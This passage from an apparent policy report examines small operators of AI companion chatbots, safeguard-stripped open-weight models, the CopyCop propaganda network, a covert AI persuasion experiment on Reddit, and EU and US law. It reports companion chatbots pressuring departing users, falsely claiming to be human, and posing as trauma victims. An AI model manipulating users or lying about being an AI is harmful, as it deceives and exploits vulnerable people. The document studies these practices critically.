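Many people run models themselves. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, security researchers scanned the internet for 293 days to find computers running models with one popular program. They found 175,108 that outsiders could reach, in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 stayed online and accounted for most of the activity. At least 201 had standing instructions telling the model to ignore safety limits.

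SentinelLABS researchers failed to classify the type of network for nearly a fifth of these machines. They call those machines anonymous, which is a little too strong, because an unclassified network may still have a traceable owner. Most of all the machines found probably have nothing to do with companions, and many owners may have exposed them by accident. The scan missed every machine properly closed to outsiders, so it can't show how many operators run their own models.

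### Copies without safeguards

Few operators need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because other people publish models with them already removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Others had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 for each original. Taking down an original therefore does little to stop people from getting it. One account that had published 936 of the copies later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that its models remain in circulation.

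*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found many more altered models on Hugging Face, 11,598 in all, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The average is a poor guide to the typical model because the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten must account for at least 14% of the total. One person can also download a model many times, so these figures don't measure how many people use the models.

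10a Labs also looked for software built on altered models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. General chatbots made up 37%, and a quarter of all the projects had an openly malicious purpose, such as fraud or hacking. Only 92 were for sexual role play or storytelling, and these attracted little attention from other programmers. The counts are rough, since GPT-5 sorted the projects and nobody measured its accuracy. A project on GitHub may also have no users except its author.

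Companies sell altered models too. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Californian startup that offers a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), but that skill matters less when anyone can download or rent an altered model.

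For most kinds of influence, however, an operator has little need for an altered model. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well with its safeguards as without them, and ordinary models readily sold sponsored books. Removing safeguards matters more for a character that talks about sex or encourages self-harm, because many standard models would refuse to play one. For an operator who wants to flatter users or slant advice, the main advantage of downloaded weights is that no AI company can see what the operator is doing.

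### Companion sites run by one or two people

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes several very small operators. One is Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it alone from Paris. Seewa AI launched in March 2026 and soon had nearly 400 users, who had exchanged around 5,000 messages with its characters. It earned roughly $100 a month.

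Most users seem to have barely tried it. Five thousand messages among 400 people is about a dozen each. Subscriptions cost $12.49 or $24.99 a month, so $100 means between four and eight subscribers. But Campo said that some users talked about their daily lives and became attached, and there could easily be a few such people even with an average of a dozen messages.

Campo could read everything users wrote, although the site told them that their conversations were encrypted and private. Users also sent photographs, about a third of which the site's software labelled "intimate". If someone stayed away for several days, an automated system sent an email based on their last conversation. The Bureau's example, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?", uses something the person confided to bring them back. A large company could do the same, but one man set this up on a site that earned very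 little. The Bureau gives no figures on whether the emails brought people back.

OpenCharacter grew much larger. Its developer, Minh Luong, told the Bureau that it had 100,000 users and that he ran it alone until he sold it to an undisclosed buyer. He said the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. If his figures are right, about 1,000 people spent at least three hours a day on a site run by one person. Luong may have rounded up, and nobody appears to have audited his numbers.

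Small sites benefited when Character.AI restricted access for teenagers. Luong got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. The Canadian founder of another site, HereHaven, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". A married couple in Romania run a role-play app called AICHIKI and read the conversations their system flags. The husband said stronger age checks would drive users away.

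Across dozens of companion and role-play platforms, the Bureau found characters built around bullying, coercion and self-harm, some of them in places that attract young users. Age checks were often just a box to tick. This is good evidence that very small operators can reach vulnerable people and try to keep them attached, but not that they change what those people believe. The founders talked about growth and income, and the Bureau reports no hidden political aim.

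### Which models the small sites use

The Bureau does not name the model behind Seewa, so Seewa is an example of a very small operator but may not be one of open weights. According to its website, OpenCharacter used open models in 2024 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the many companies that run models. Even this one-person site therefore depended at first on other companies, which could have refused its business. Luong later let users connect models of their own, including some without safeguards.

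Using OpenRouter's records, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that role play made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models processed on the service. Closed models handled about 70% of all role play there in May 2025 but 42% by late 2025, when open-weight models handled more than half.

The researchers worked for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They measured the amount of text rather than the number of users, so a few people who write for hours could account for much of it. The role-play category also included games and adult content, and the software that assigned categories processed only a small sample of prompts from customers who had agreed to share them. Still, the change is large, and it fits the researchers' explanation that open models have fewer content filters and are easier to customise.

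These records cover only operators who go through OpenRouter, so they leave out anyone running a model at home. As a result, there is the least evidence about the operators with the least oversight. Users can seldom fill this gap. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* reports that customers now struggle to tell which model a company's chatbot uses, even though that model's hidden biases could shape the answers.

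### A propaganda network with its own models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, probably runs altered models on its own servers. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, the network had created at least 300 websites that year, many of them posing as local news outlets. The company thinks CopyCop likely wrote articles for them with altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.

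The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, had spoken about an "uncensored" Llama model. A television interview with him showed code for running models locally. One published article also contained a stray note from the model, with a stated knowledge cutoff close to that of a Llama 3 model.

CopyCop used its models to write and rewrite articles, not to converse with readers, so the case provides no evidence about persuasion by chatbots. CopyCop is also not a small independent operator, since the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, reportedly paid for its servers.

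Even with that support, the network had trouble with its models. It published several articles with notes about the rewriting still attached. Recorded Future suggests that removing safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions, which would make such mistakes more common. Dougan also complained that there were no good models for amplifying Russian news, because Western ones had a Western bias. An operator who downloads a model also gets its developer's leanings, which may be hard to train away.

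The models made it cheap to fill hundreds of websites, but producing text was not enough to attract readers. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's original stories or received any mention on social media. Recorded Future still considers CopyCop's impact significant, largely because sympathetic influencers spread its stories to their existing audiences.

### A thousand operators

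A site with 400 users cannot change a country's politics, but many such sites together might. In a country of 10 million people, 1,000 operators with 400 users each would reach 400,000 people, or 4% of the population, if nobody used more than one.

Suppose also that each operator wants to change opinion on the rent law and moves its users by 5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on average opinion depends on how far the operators agree:

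average shift = share of people reached × effect on each × (share of operators pushing for the law − share pushing against it)

| Operators' aims | Shift in the country's average opinion | People moved by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 push for the law | 0.04 × 5 × 1 = 0.2 points | 400,000 |
| 600 push for it, 400 against | 0.04 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.04 points | 400,000 |
| 500 push each way | 0 | 400,000 |

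If each operator chose a side by tossing a coin, one side would typically have about 32 more operators than the other, and the average would move by less than a hundredth of a point, too little for an opinion poll to detect. But 400,000 people would have changed their views, and those pushed in opposite directions would be 10 points further apart.

Harm to individuals does not cancel in this way, so looking only at average opinion would miss it. Suppose one user in 100 makes a disastrous decision on a chatbot's advice, such as taking out a ruinous loan or cutting off a sister. That is 4,000 people, whichever way the operators lean. A woman who has lost her savings gains nothing because another chatbot talked a stranger out of the same investment.

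Operators can also influence users in the same direction without coordinating. Most companion site operators want people to stay longer and pay, whatever their politics. Five of the six popular apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested pressured users who said goodbye. A thousand operators with that business model would all tend to make their users more dependent.

A shared model could have a similar effect. SentinelLABS found that the same three model families, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, were the most common however it counted, and concluded that "distribution is decentralized, but dependency is centralized". 10a Labs traced 30% of the projects it found to one family of altered models. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one raised belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points, though nobody had told the chatbot to argue for this. If all 1,000 operators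 used a model with that tendency, the country's average would rise by 0.04 × 4.9, or about 0.2 points. The shift would be just as large if every operator deliberately campaigned on the same side of the rent law.

Dependence on a few models may be weakening, at least among operators who rent them. Aubakirova and colleagues report that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight use on OpenRouter in late 2024, but that a year later no model had more than a quarter. Fine-tuning and system prompts can also make two chatbots with the same base model behave quite differently.

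The example overstates small operators' influence in other ways. It assumes 1,000 platforms in one medium-sized country, while the Bureau describes dozens of do-it-yourself platforms. If all 1,000 resembled Seewa, they would have 4,000 to 8,000 subscribers in total, less than 0.1 percent of the population. An effect of 5 points is also probably too high for users who send a companion chatbot a dozen messages and never mention rent.

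### Cheap models and scarce audiences

People who worry about small operators can point out that these operators now need few resources. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). With the help of a larger scoring model, a model small enough to run on a laptop has matched a former frontier model at persuasion. Luong wrote that someone like him could build a site like his "in a weekend". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models cross borders and allow misuse that nobody can monitor.

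But having a capable model does not guarantee an audience. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) reports that the top 10% of 337 companion apps took 89% of the revenue. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) estimates that general assistants such as ChatGPT received between 34% and 86% of all companion-related visits to 110 platforms. The range is wide because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the assistants' use is companionship. Even at the low end, a few large firms received about a third of the visits.

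A large firm can therefore shift public opinion more than small operators can, even if it influences each user much less. In the imaginary country, an assistant with 5 million users would need to move each of them by only 0.4 points to match all 1,000 small operators pushing together. Its influence would also go in one direction, because one company controls it. But journalists and researchers test the big assistants constantly, while hardly anyone tests a site with 400 users, and a scandal can seriously harm a big assistant's owner.

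Restricting open weights would not necessarily get rid of small operators, since many could rent closed models. Researchers would lose models they can alter, as Kirk and colleagues did to study attachment, and operators would lose an alternative to a few large suppliers. Competition can lower prices and help users find a character they prefer, though it doesn't always improve safety. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represented a bereaved mother in a case against Character.AI, told the Bureau that the rush to capture its former users was "a race to the bottom".

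Privacy is the most awkward benefit because it comes from the same loss of oversight that causes the worry. If a woman runs Mara on her own laptop, no company can read what she says about her marriage, and she can see and change Mara's instructions. If she uses a stranger's website instead, the stranger can read her conversations, though the developer of the open-weight model still can't.

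## What accountability requires and where it fails

Even if a stranger runs Mara on a small website, people may be able to hold him accountable for what she does. He may have a registered company, a bank account and a reputation to lose.

### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a journalist. Bovens was writing about public officials in the European Union, but the definition also suits private operators, because the forum need not employ the actor or have given it power.

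The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman may expose bad management and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens requires only that consequences are possible. If an app store can demand an explanation of Mara's behaviour and remove her app, it is a forum even if it never removes anything.

People often confuse accountability with moral responsibility, liability, and transparency. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. An operator who has Mara beg departing users to stay is responsible for her pleas even if nobody finds out. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and an insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that attending only to who must pay overlooks other useful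 aspects of responsibility. Transparency means making information available. An operator who publishes Mara's system prompt is transparent, but he isn't accountable if nobody can question him about it.

Accountability is about past conduct, but people who expect to be questioned about their actions may also behave better beforehand. Prevention matters a great deal for influence, because if a chatbot leads a woman to stop speaking to her sister for a year, a fine cannot give her back that time.

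In practice, holding an operator to account for its influence depends on four conditions:

1. Someone can identify the actor.
2. Someone can observe its conduct.
3. Someone can trace an effect to that conduct.
4. Someone can impose a consequence.

Three of these follow directly from Bovens's definition. A forum needs somebody to question, some conduct to ask about and some way to impose consequences. Tracing effects doesn't follow from the definition, which concerns conduct rather than results. A court awarding damages has to establish that the conduct caused harm, but an app store that forbids chatbots to beg users to stay only has to establish that Mara begged a user to stay.

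### Many hands

Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the idea to computing and added three other barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it.

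All four barriers could come up in one complaint about Mara. The operator might say the model wrote the plea. The developer might say every model makes mistakes and its licence excludes liability. The character's creator might say she only wrote a paragraph about a lonely girl.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands in a large organisation. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. The companies behind Mara have no common boss, so no one person can answer for all of them, and it would be unfair to punish a payment firm for a message it never saw. Treating each company as a single actor avoids the need to find the responsible employee, but it doesn't settle which company should answer.

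The remaining option is to judge each contribution, which is close to Thompson's own solution. He bases personal responsibility on causal and volitional criteria, roughly whether someone helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. By those criteria, Mara's operator has the weakest excuse, because it could have read her pleas and stopped them.

A very small operator may have less of this problem. Someone who writes the character, alters the model and runs the site alone has no colleagues to blame, although the model's developer still contributed.

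### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies how the machine will behave. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

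A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

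One objection starts from his concession in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warning of its dangers. People who cannot predict exactly what a machine will do can still decide whether to release it and what to check first. Similarly, a dog owner may be to blame for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite or when.

The argument also fits most chatbots less well than it fits the lift. Mara's weights normally stay the same between updates, although her stored notes change. Her operator can't predict her next sentence, but after reading a hundred conversations he would know that she pleads with people who try to leave. He could then change her instructions or switch her off.

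Finally, an operator can be held accountable without being to blame. A forum can still require him to explain what happened and put it right. Matthias himself notes that society uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

His argument is most convincing for effects an operator would not think to look for, such as the increased belief in AI consciousness that Kirk and colleagues found with warm chatbots. An operator could honestly have said he had no idea his chatbot might have that effect. The excuse gets weaker once researchers have published the result.

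### Three operators

The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of operator.

| Condition | Large assistant provider | Mid-sized companion company | One person running an altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the actor | Yes | Usually | Often, through a web host or payment firm; difficult if the site is free and anonymous |
| Observe the conduct | Partly: anyone can test the replies, but instructions and logs are private | Partly: testers can pose as users, and lawsuits can bring out documents | Only if a tester finds the site, a user shares a chat or the operator talks |
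| Trace the effects | Possible for the company, which can run randomised trials; hard for outsiders | Sometimes in individual cases | Sometimes in individual cases; small average effects are almost impossible to detect |
| Impose a consequence | Yes, though the company can absorb large costs | Yes, and a serious one may threaten the business | Weak if the operator has little money, lives abroad or can reopen under another name |

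Outsiders noticed quickly when Grok began raising South Africa in unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that independent auditors could catch subtler attempts at influence by sending an assistant the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become more political.

Large companies also have staff who may speak out. *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (Moure and Strauss, 2025) reports that The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's companion characters and found few safeguards against sexual conversations, even with users who said they were under age. Several whistleblowers said that pressure from Mark Zuckerberg had led to a premature release. Meta replied that the newspaper's tests did not represent ordinary use, and Moure and Strauss challenged it to publish statistics to prove it. This exchange included questions, an explanation and a judgement, but nothing obliged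 Meta to produce the statistics.

A large provider can also hold its own customers to account. Moure and Strauss describe a report by Anthropic on a business that sold political influence and used Claude to manage dozens of fake accounts. Anthropic could find the business because Claude was running on servers that Anthropic could monitor.

One mid-sized company, Character.AI, has faced lawsuits after a teenager's suicide and after a chatbot advised another teenager to kill his parents. Litigation can reveal conduct as well as punish it. Texas court documents, for example, revealed the service's use of human-like cues. Researchers can also test the service from outside, as De Freitas and colleagues did, but they can only sample its characters because users have written millions of them.

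One-person operators are not always anonymous. Noé Campo and Minh Luong, the one-person operators in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's report, both spoke to the Bureau under their own names. But people who agree to be interviewed are probably easier to hold to account than those who don't. Luong has also sold OpenCharacter, so its users may not know who can read their conversations.

Such operators also face weaker consequences. Campo's site earned about $100 a month, so he could close it and lose little. The claim that nobody can hold small operators accountable is too strong as a general rule, but it is probably right about someone who runs a model at home, anonymously and without taking payments, at least until a user suffers harm serious enough for the police to investigate.

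### A secret experiment on Reddit

In one well-documented case of covert AI persuasion, the people responsible revealed their own involvement. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts. The system behind the accounts generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a language model chose one through a tournament.

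To personalise some replies, another model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes that model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) report that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

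The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators on 17 March 2025, as their approved study plan required. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told the forum's users on 26 April. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit had already identified most of the accounts. The moderators' announcement supports this, since it lists only 13 as still active. But Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had not known about the experiment, so it had evidently caught many of the accounts without learning what they were for.

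Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but told the moderators that it had no legal power to prevent publication. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

It was still unclear who should answer for the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university then said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left before the study began. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and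 to follow Reddit's rules, but the advice was not binding. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university and the moderators also withheld the researchers' names.

The decision not to publish punished the researchers, but it also removed evidence about the experiment's effects. Moure and Strauss report that, according to the draft, the bots were far more persuasive than humans, and note that outsiders will now struggle to check this.

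The comments are still available for study because Reddit let the moderators release an archive. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label them, and it labeled 43% as claiming an identity in the first person and 65% as appealing to personal experience. Anyone who knows that no human wrote the comments can tell that such claims were false, without measuring whether they persuaded anyone. The archive doesn't show which model wrote which comment, so it can't be used to compare the developers' models.

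*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes another Reddit experiment conducted without informed consent. Automated accounts gave users awards, with some presented as human and others declared as bots. The researchers plan to reveal the accounts in a public post when the study is published. In both cases, the public learns about the experiment because academics disclose it. A commercial operator usually has no ethics committee that expects such disclosure.

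### How many users it takes to detect an effect

Suppose a companion site has 400 users, and its operator secretly instructs the chatbot to argue against the rent law with a random half of them. An investigator then asks all 400 about the law. The number of people needed in each group to detect a persuasive effect is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five.

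With 200 people in each group, the smallest effect the investigator can reliably detect is √(15.7 ÷ 200), or about 0.28 SD. In the field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument produced an effect of 0.034 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take 15.7 ÷ 0.034², or about 13,600 people in each group. The investigator would have to combine 68 sites of this size, all with effects in the same direction.

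This assumes that everyone answers, that users do not influence one another and that the investigator questions them only once, after the conversations. Better designs need fewer people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, was 0.018 SD. A simple comparison of the same 2,566 people would have given about 0.040 SD. Because the number of people needed is proportional to the square of this error, a design as precise as theirs needs about a fifth as many people as a simple comparison.

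| Effect | Size (SD) | People per group, simple test | People per group, more precise design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 120 | 25 |
| Covert argument, among people it reached | 0.068 | 3,400 | 690 |
| Covert argument, averaged over everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,750 |

Researchers could therefore detect a large effect from a small site, but they would miss small effects even with a very good design. Real investigators would also seldom have a proper control group, because most operators probably give all their users much the same instructions, and people who never use the site may differ from its users in many other ways. The operator could assign users at random, but an operator with something to hide has little reason to do so.

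Severe harm to one person may be easier to trace than a slight change in hundreds of people. If Mara urges her user every night to cut off her sister, and the user writes back that she has finally done it, a court can treat the messages much as it would treat letters from a manipulative friend. It would still have to consider whether the user would have cut off her sister anyway.

Establishing conduct takes much less data. A single system prompt that tells Mara to make users feel guilty is good evidence of the operator's intent, and a few dozen transcripts can show how she usually behaves. This evidence is a poor guide to whether she succeeded, since Shen and colleagues found that scores from manipulation detectors barely correlated with changes in belief. But a forum that judges conduct doesn't need to know whether she succeeded. Its main difficulty is getting the transcripts. A user can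 hand over her own, but the operator holds everyone else's, and reading those without permission would invade the privacy of the people the forum wants to protect.

### Is this just spam and fraud again?

A sceptic could say that small operators have always been hard to police. Food inspectors cannot watch every kitchen, fraudsters use false names, and few people know who sends their spam. Societies manage by acting on complaints, blocking what they can and punishing some offenders. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and removed nearly 2 million fake votes a day. A platform can reduce spam without holding each spammer to account.

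The sceptic is right that much of what small companion sites do is familiar consumer deception, such as falsely promising private conversations or hiding charges. The comparison with fraud works less well when the harm is a changed belief. A fraud victim usually notices eventually that money is missing, but someone who has come to think worse of her sister may never suspect the chatbot, so she has no reason to complain. Similarly, most shoppers in the sponsored-book experiment reported no bias.

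Private conversation is also harder to inspect than public speech. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how European public broadcasters found coordinated manipulation in a set of at least 17.5 million comments on their own Instagram and Facebook accounts. The broadcasters could compare comments from different accounts, but each of Mara's users sees only her own chat. Spam filters can look for the same message sent to thousands of people, but Mara writes a new message each time.

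Human con artists and controlling partners work in private too, but they can give their full attention to only a few people at a time. One person with a rented server can run hundreds of such relationships at once.

In one way, though, a chatbot is easier to investigate than a human persuader. A conversation on a doorstep usually leaves no record, while a chatbot's operator often stores every message and the instructions the chatbot was given. These records could be excellent evidence if a forum can demand them before the operator deletes them.

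## What existing law requires, and of whom

A regulator can demand an operator's records only if a law gives it authority over that operator. Suppose one man in Lyon runs Mara. He has altered an open-weight model, rents a server for it and earns about $100 a month from users in Europe and the United States. He has no lawyer and may never have read a law on AI, but several apply to him.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

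The European Union's AI Act takes effect in stages. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". A lawful persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". The advocate, the chatbot that gives only the facts against a rent law, would not fit that description if it hid that it had taken a side. It would probably still be legal, because turning someone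 against a rent law is hardly a significant harm.

The condition about harm also keeps most of what Mara does outside the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacity of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Keeping a user in a chat for another minute is far less harmful than that, though talking her into a ruinous loan would be much closer. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, but many lonely people are also old, disabled or poor.

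Article 5 has no exemption for small businesses or open-source software, so it covers the man in Lyon. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the system of supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized".

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but added two bans, which took effect on 2 December. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break these bans unintentionally if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans are relevant to companions that send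 pictures, particularly if someone has removed the image model's safeguards. They do not affect text conversations about adult characters.

### The duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that their chatbots tell people they are talking to an AI system. Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The man in Lyon is therefore a provider, although someone else trained his model. A man running the same site from Canada would be one too if he offered it to people in the EU.

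The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they count as high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. An open-source companion must therefore still disclose that it is an AI.

Whether people who alter models have this duty depends on whether they offer a system or only a model. A company that retrains someone else's system and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the weights for free has no duty under Article 50, because a model alone is only a component of a system. The Commission only encourages such people to make disclosure easier for whoever builds on their work.

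The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, someone who alters a model generally takes on those duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Fine-tuning a model to act as a companion uses far less, so a company that does only that generally doesn't have those duties.

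Purely private use is also exempt. A woman who runs Mara on her own laptop, for herself, owes nobody a notice.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they are fairly specific about companions. One prominent notice before the first conversation is enough for most chatbots. Where users may become attached or dependent, providers will probably need to repeat the notice. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor a vague word such as "assistant" is enough. Providers must also design the system to say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. They can skip the notice if it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine, but the Commission reads that exception narrowly and does not accept that people recognise chatbots just because they know chatbots exist.

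Providers must also mark generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The amendment did not extend the deadline for telling users that they are talking to an AI.

Who enforces the law depends on who trained the model. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers whose chatbots are built on their own models, such as Meta. National authorities supervise everyone else, including the man in Lyon, and take complaints from anyone.

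The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. A small site that earns $100 a month, or $1,200 a year, could therefore be fined at most $36. A national authority can also order the system off the market, which would hurt the operator more, though he could reopen under another name.

### California, New York and Connecticut

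California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots directly. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. An operator is any person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, regardless of the size of the business or who developed the model. The user who wrote Mara's character and the developer of the underlying model are not operators unless they also offer the platform. This definition avoids much of the argument about which of many contributors is responsible.

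The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If it knows that a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that a company can therefore face a lawsuit even if no regulator has acted. One successful claim would cost the man in Lyon at least ten months' income, far more than his largest possible fine under Article 50. But a Californian would have to find him, prove an injury and collect the money in France, and few lawyers would take the case.

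New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, whatever the user's age, and a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. It applies to individuals as well as companies. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Connecticut's SB 5, as Mills describes it, deals mainly with protecting minors.

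It is less clear whether these laws cover general assistants, which people use for companionship far more often than purpose-built apps. Rijo reports that California and New York exclude customer-service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help. California also excludes bots inside video games and standalone voice assistants. A court would have to decide whether an assistant sold for office work becomes a companion when a user confides in it every night. The definitions suggest that what a product does should count for more than its label, but companies could use the exclusions to argue that their assistants are exempt.

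### Companions that said they were human

Asking a companion whether it is human is an easy check on compliance with disclosure rules. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes the answers of seven chatbots on five services in November 2026. Five claimed to be human. One on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", and an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI told her he was "quite human". Characters on Nomi and Kindroid made similar claims, though the one on Kindroid added that it had lived unnaturally long. A second character on Nastia said it was "not quite human". Only Pi said plainly that it was an AI.

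Seven conversations can't show how common such answers are, and Phillips does not say how she chose the characters. Some were obviously role-play, since a user who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde presumably knows he is dead. Her screenshots may also leave out notices elsewhere on the page, which could satisfy the Californian rule even if the character contradicted them. Phillips works in Britain, so the services may behave differently for users in the EU.

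Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a chatbot must disclose its nature whenever someone asks. When Phillips tried a second time, asking whether anyone on the platform was an AI, the Nomi character replied that it could not say whether it was one.

These services have names, websites and paying customers, and the test takes about a minute. An authority could repeat it on a hundred apps without seeing anyone's private chats or system prompts. If companions sold in the EU give the same answers, the obstacle to enforcement is that no authority has checked or acted. But Article 50 had applied for only three months when Phillips ran her tests, so it is too early to say that authorities have failed to enforce it.

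Full compliance with these laws would also leave much of the influence in place. The Replika user who worried about leaving her companion alone knew that it was a program. In the sponsored-book experiment, a warning and labels barely reduced sales. Mara's user could read a notice that Mara is an AI and still not know who wrote Mara's instructions or what the writer wants.

### Privacy and consumer law

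The largest European penalty against a companion service so far came under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. Mills reports that the authority found inadequate age checks, no sufficient legal basis for processing users' emotional data, and too little openness about how Luka used that data.

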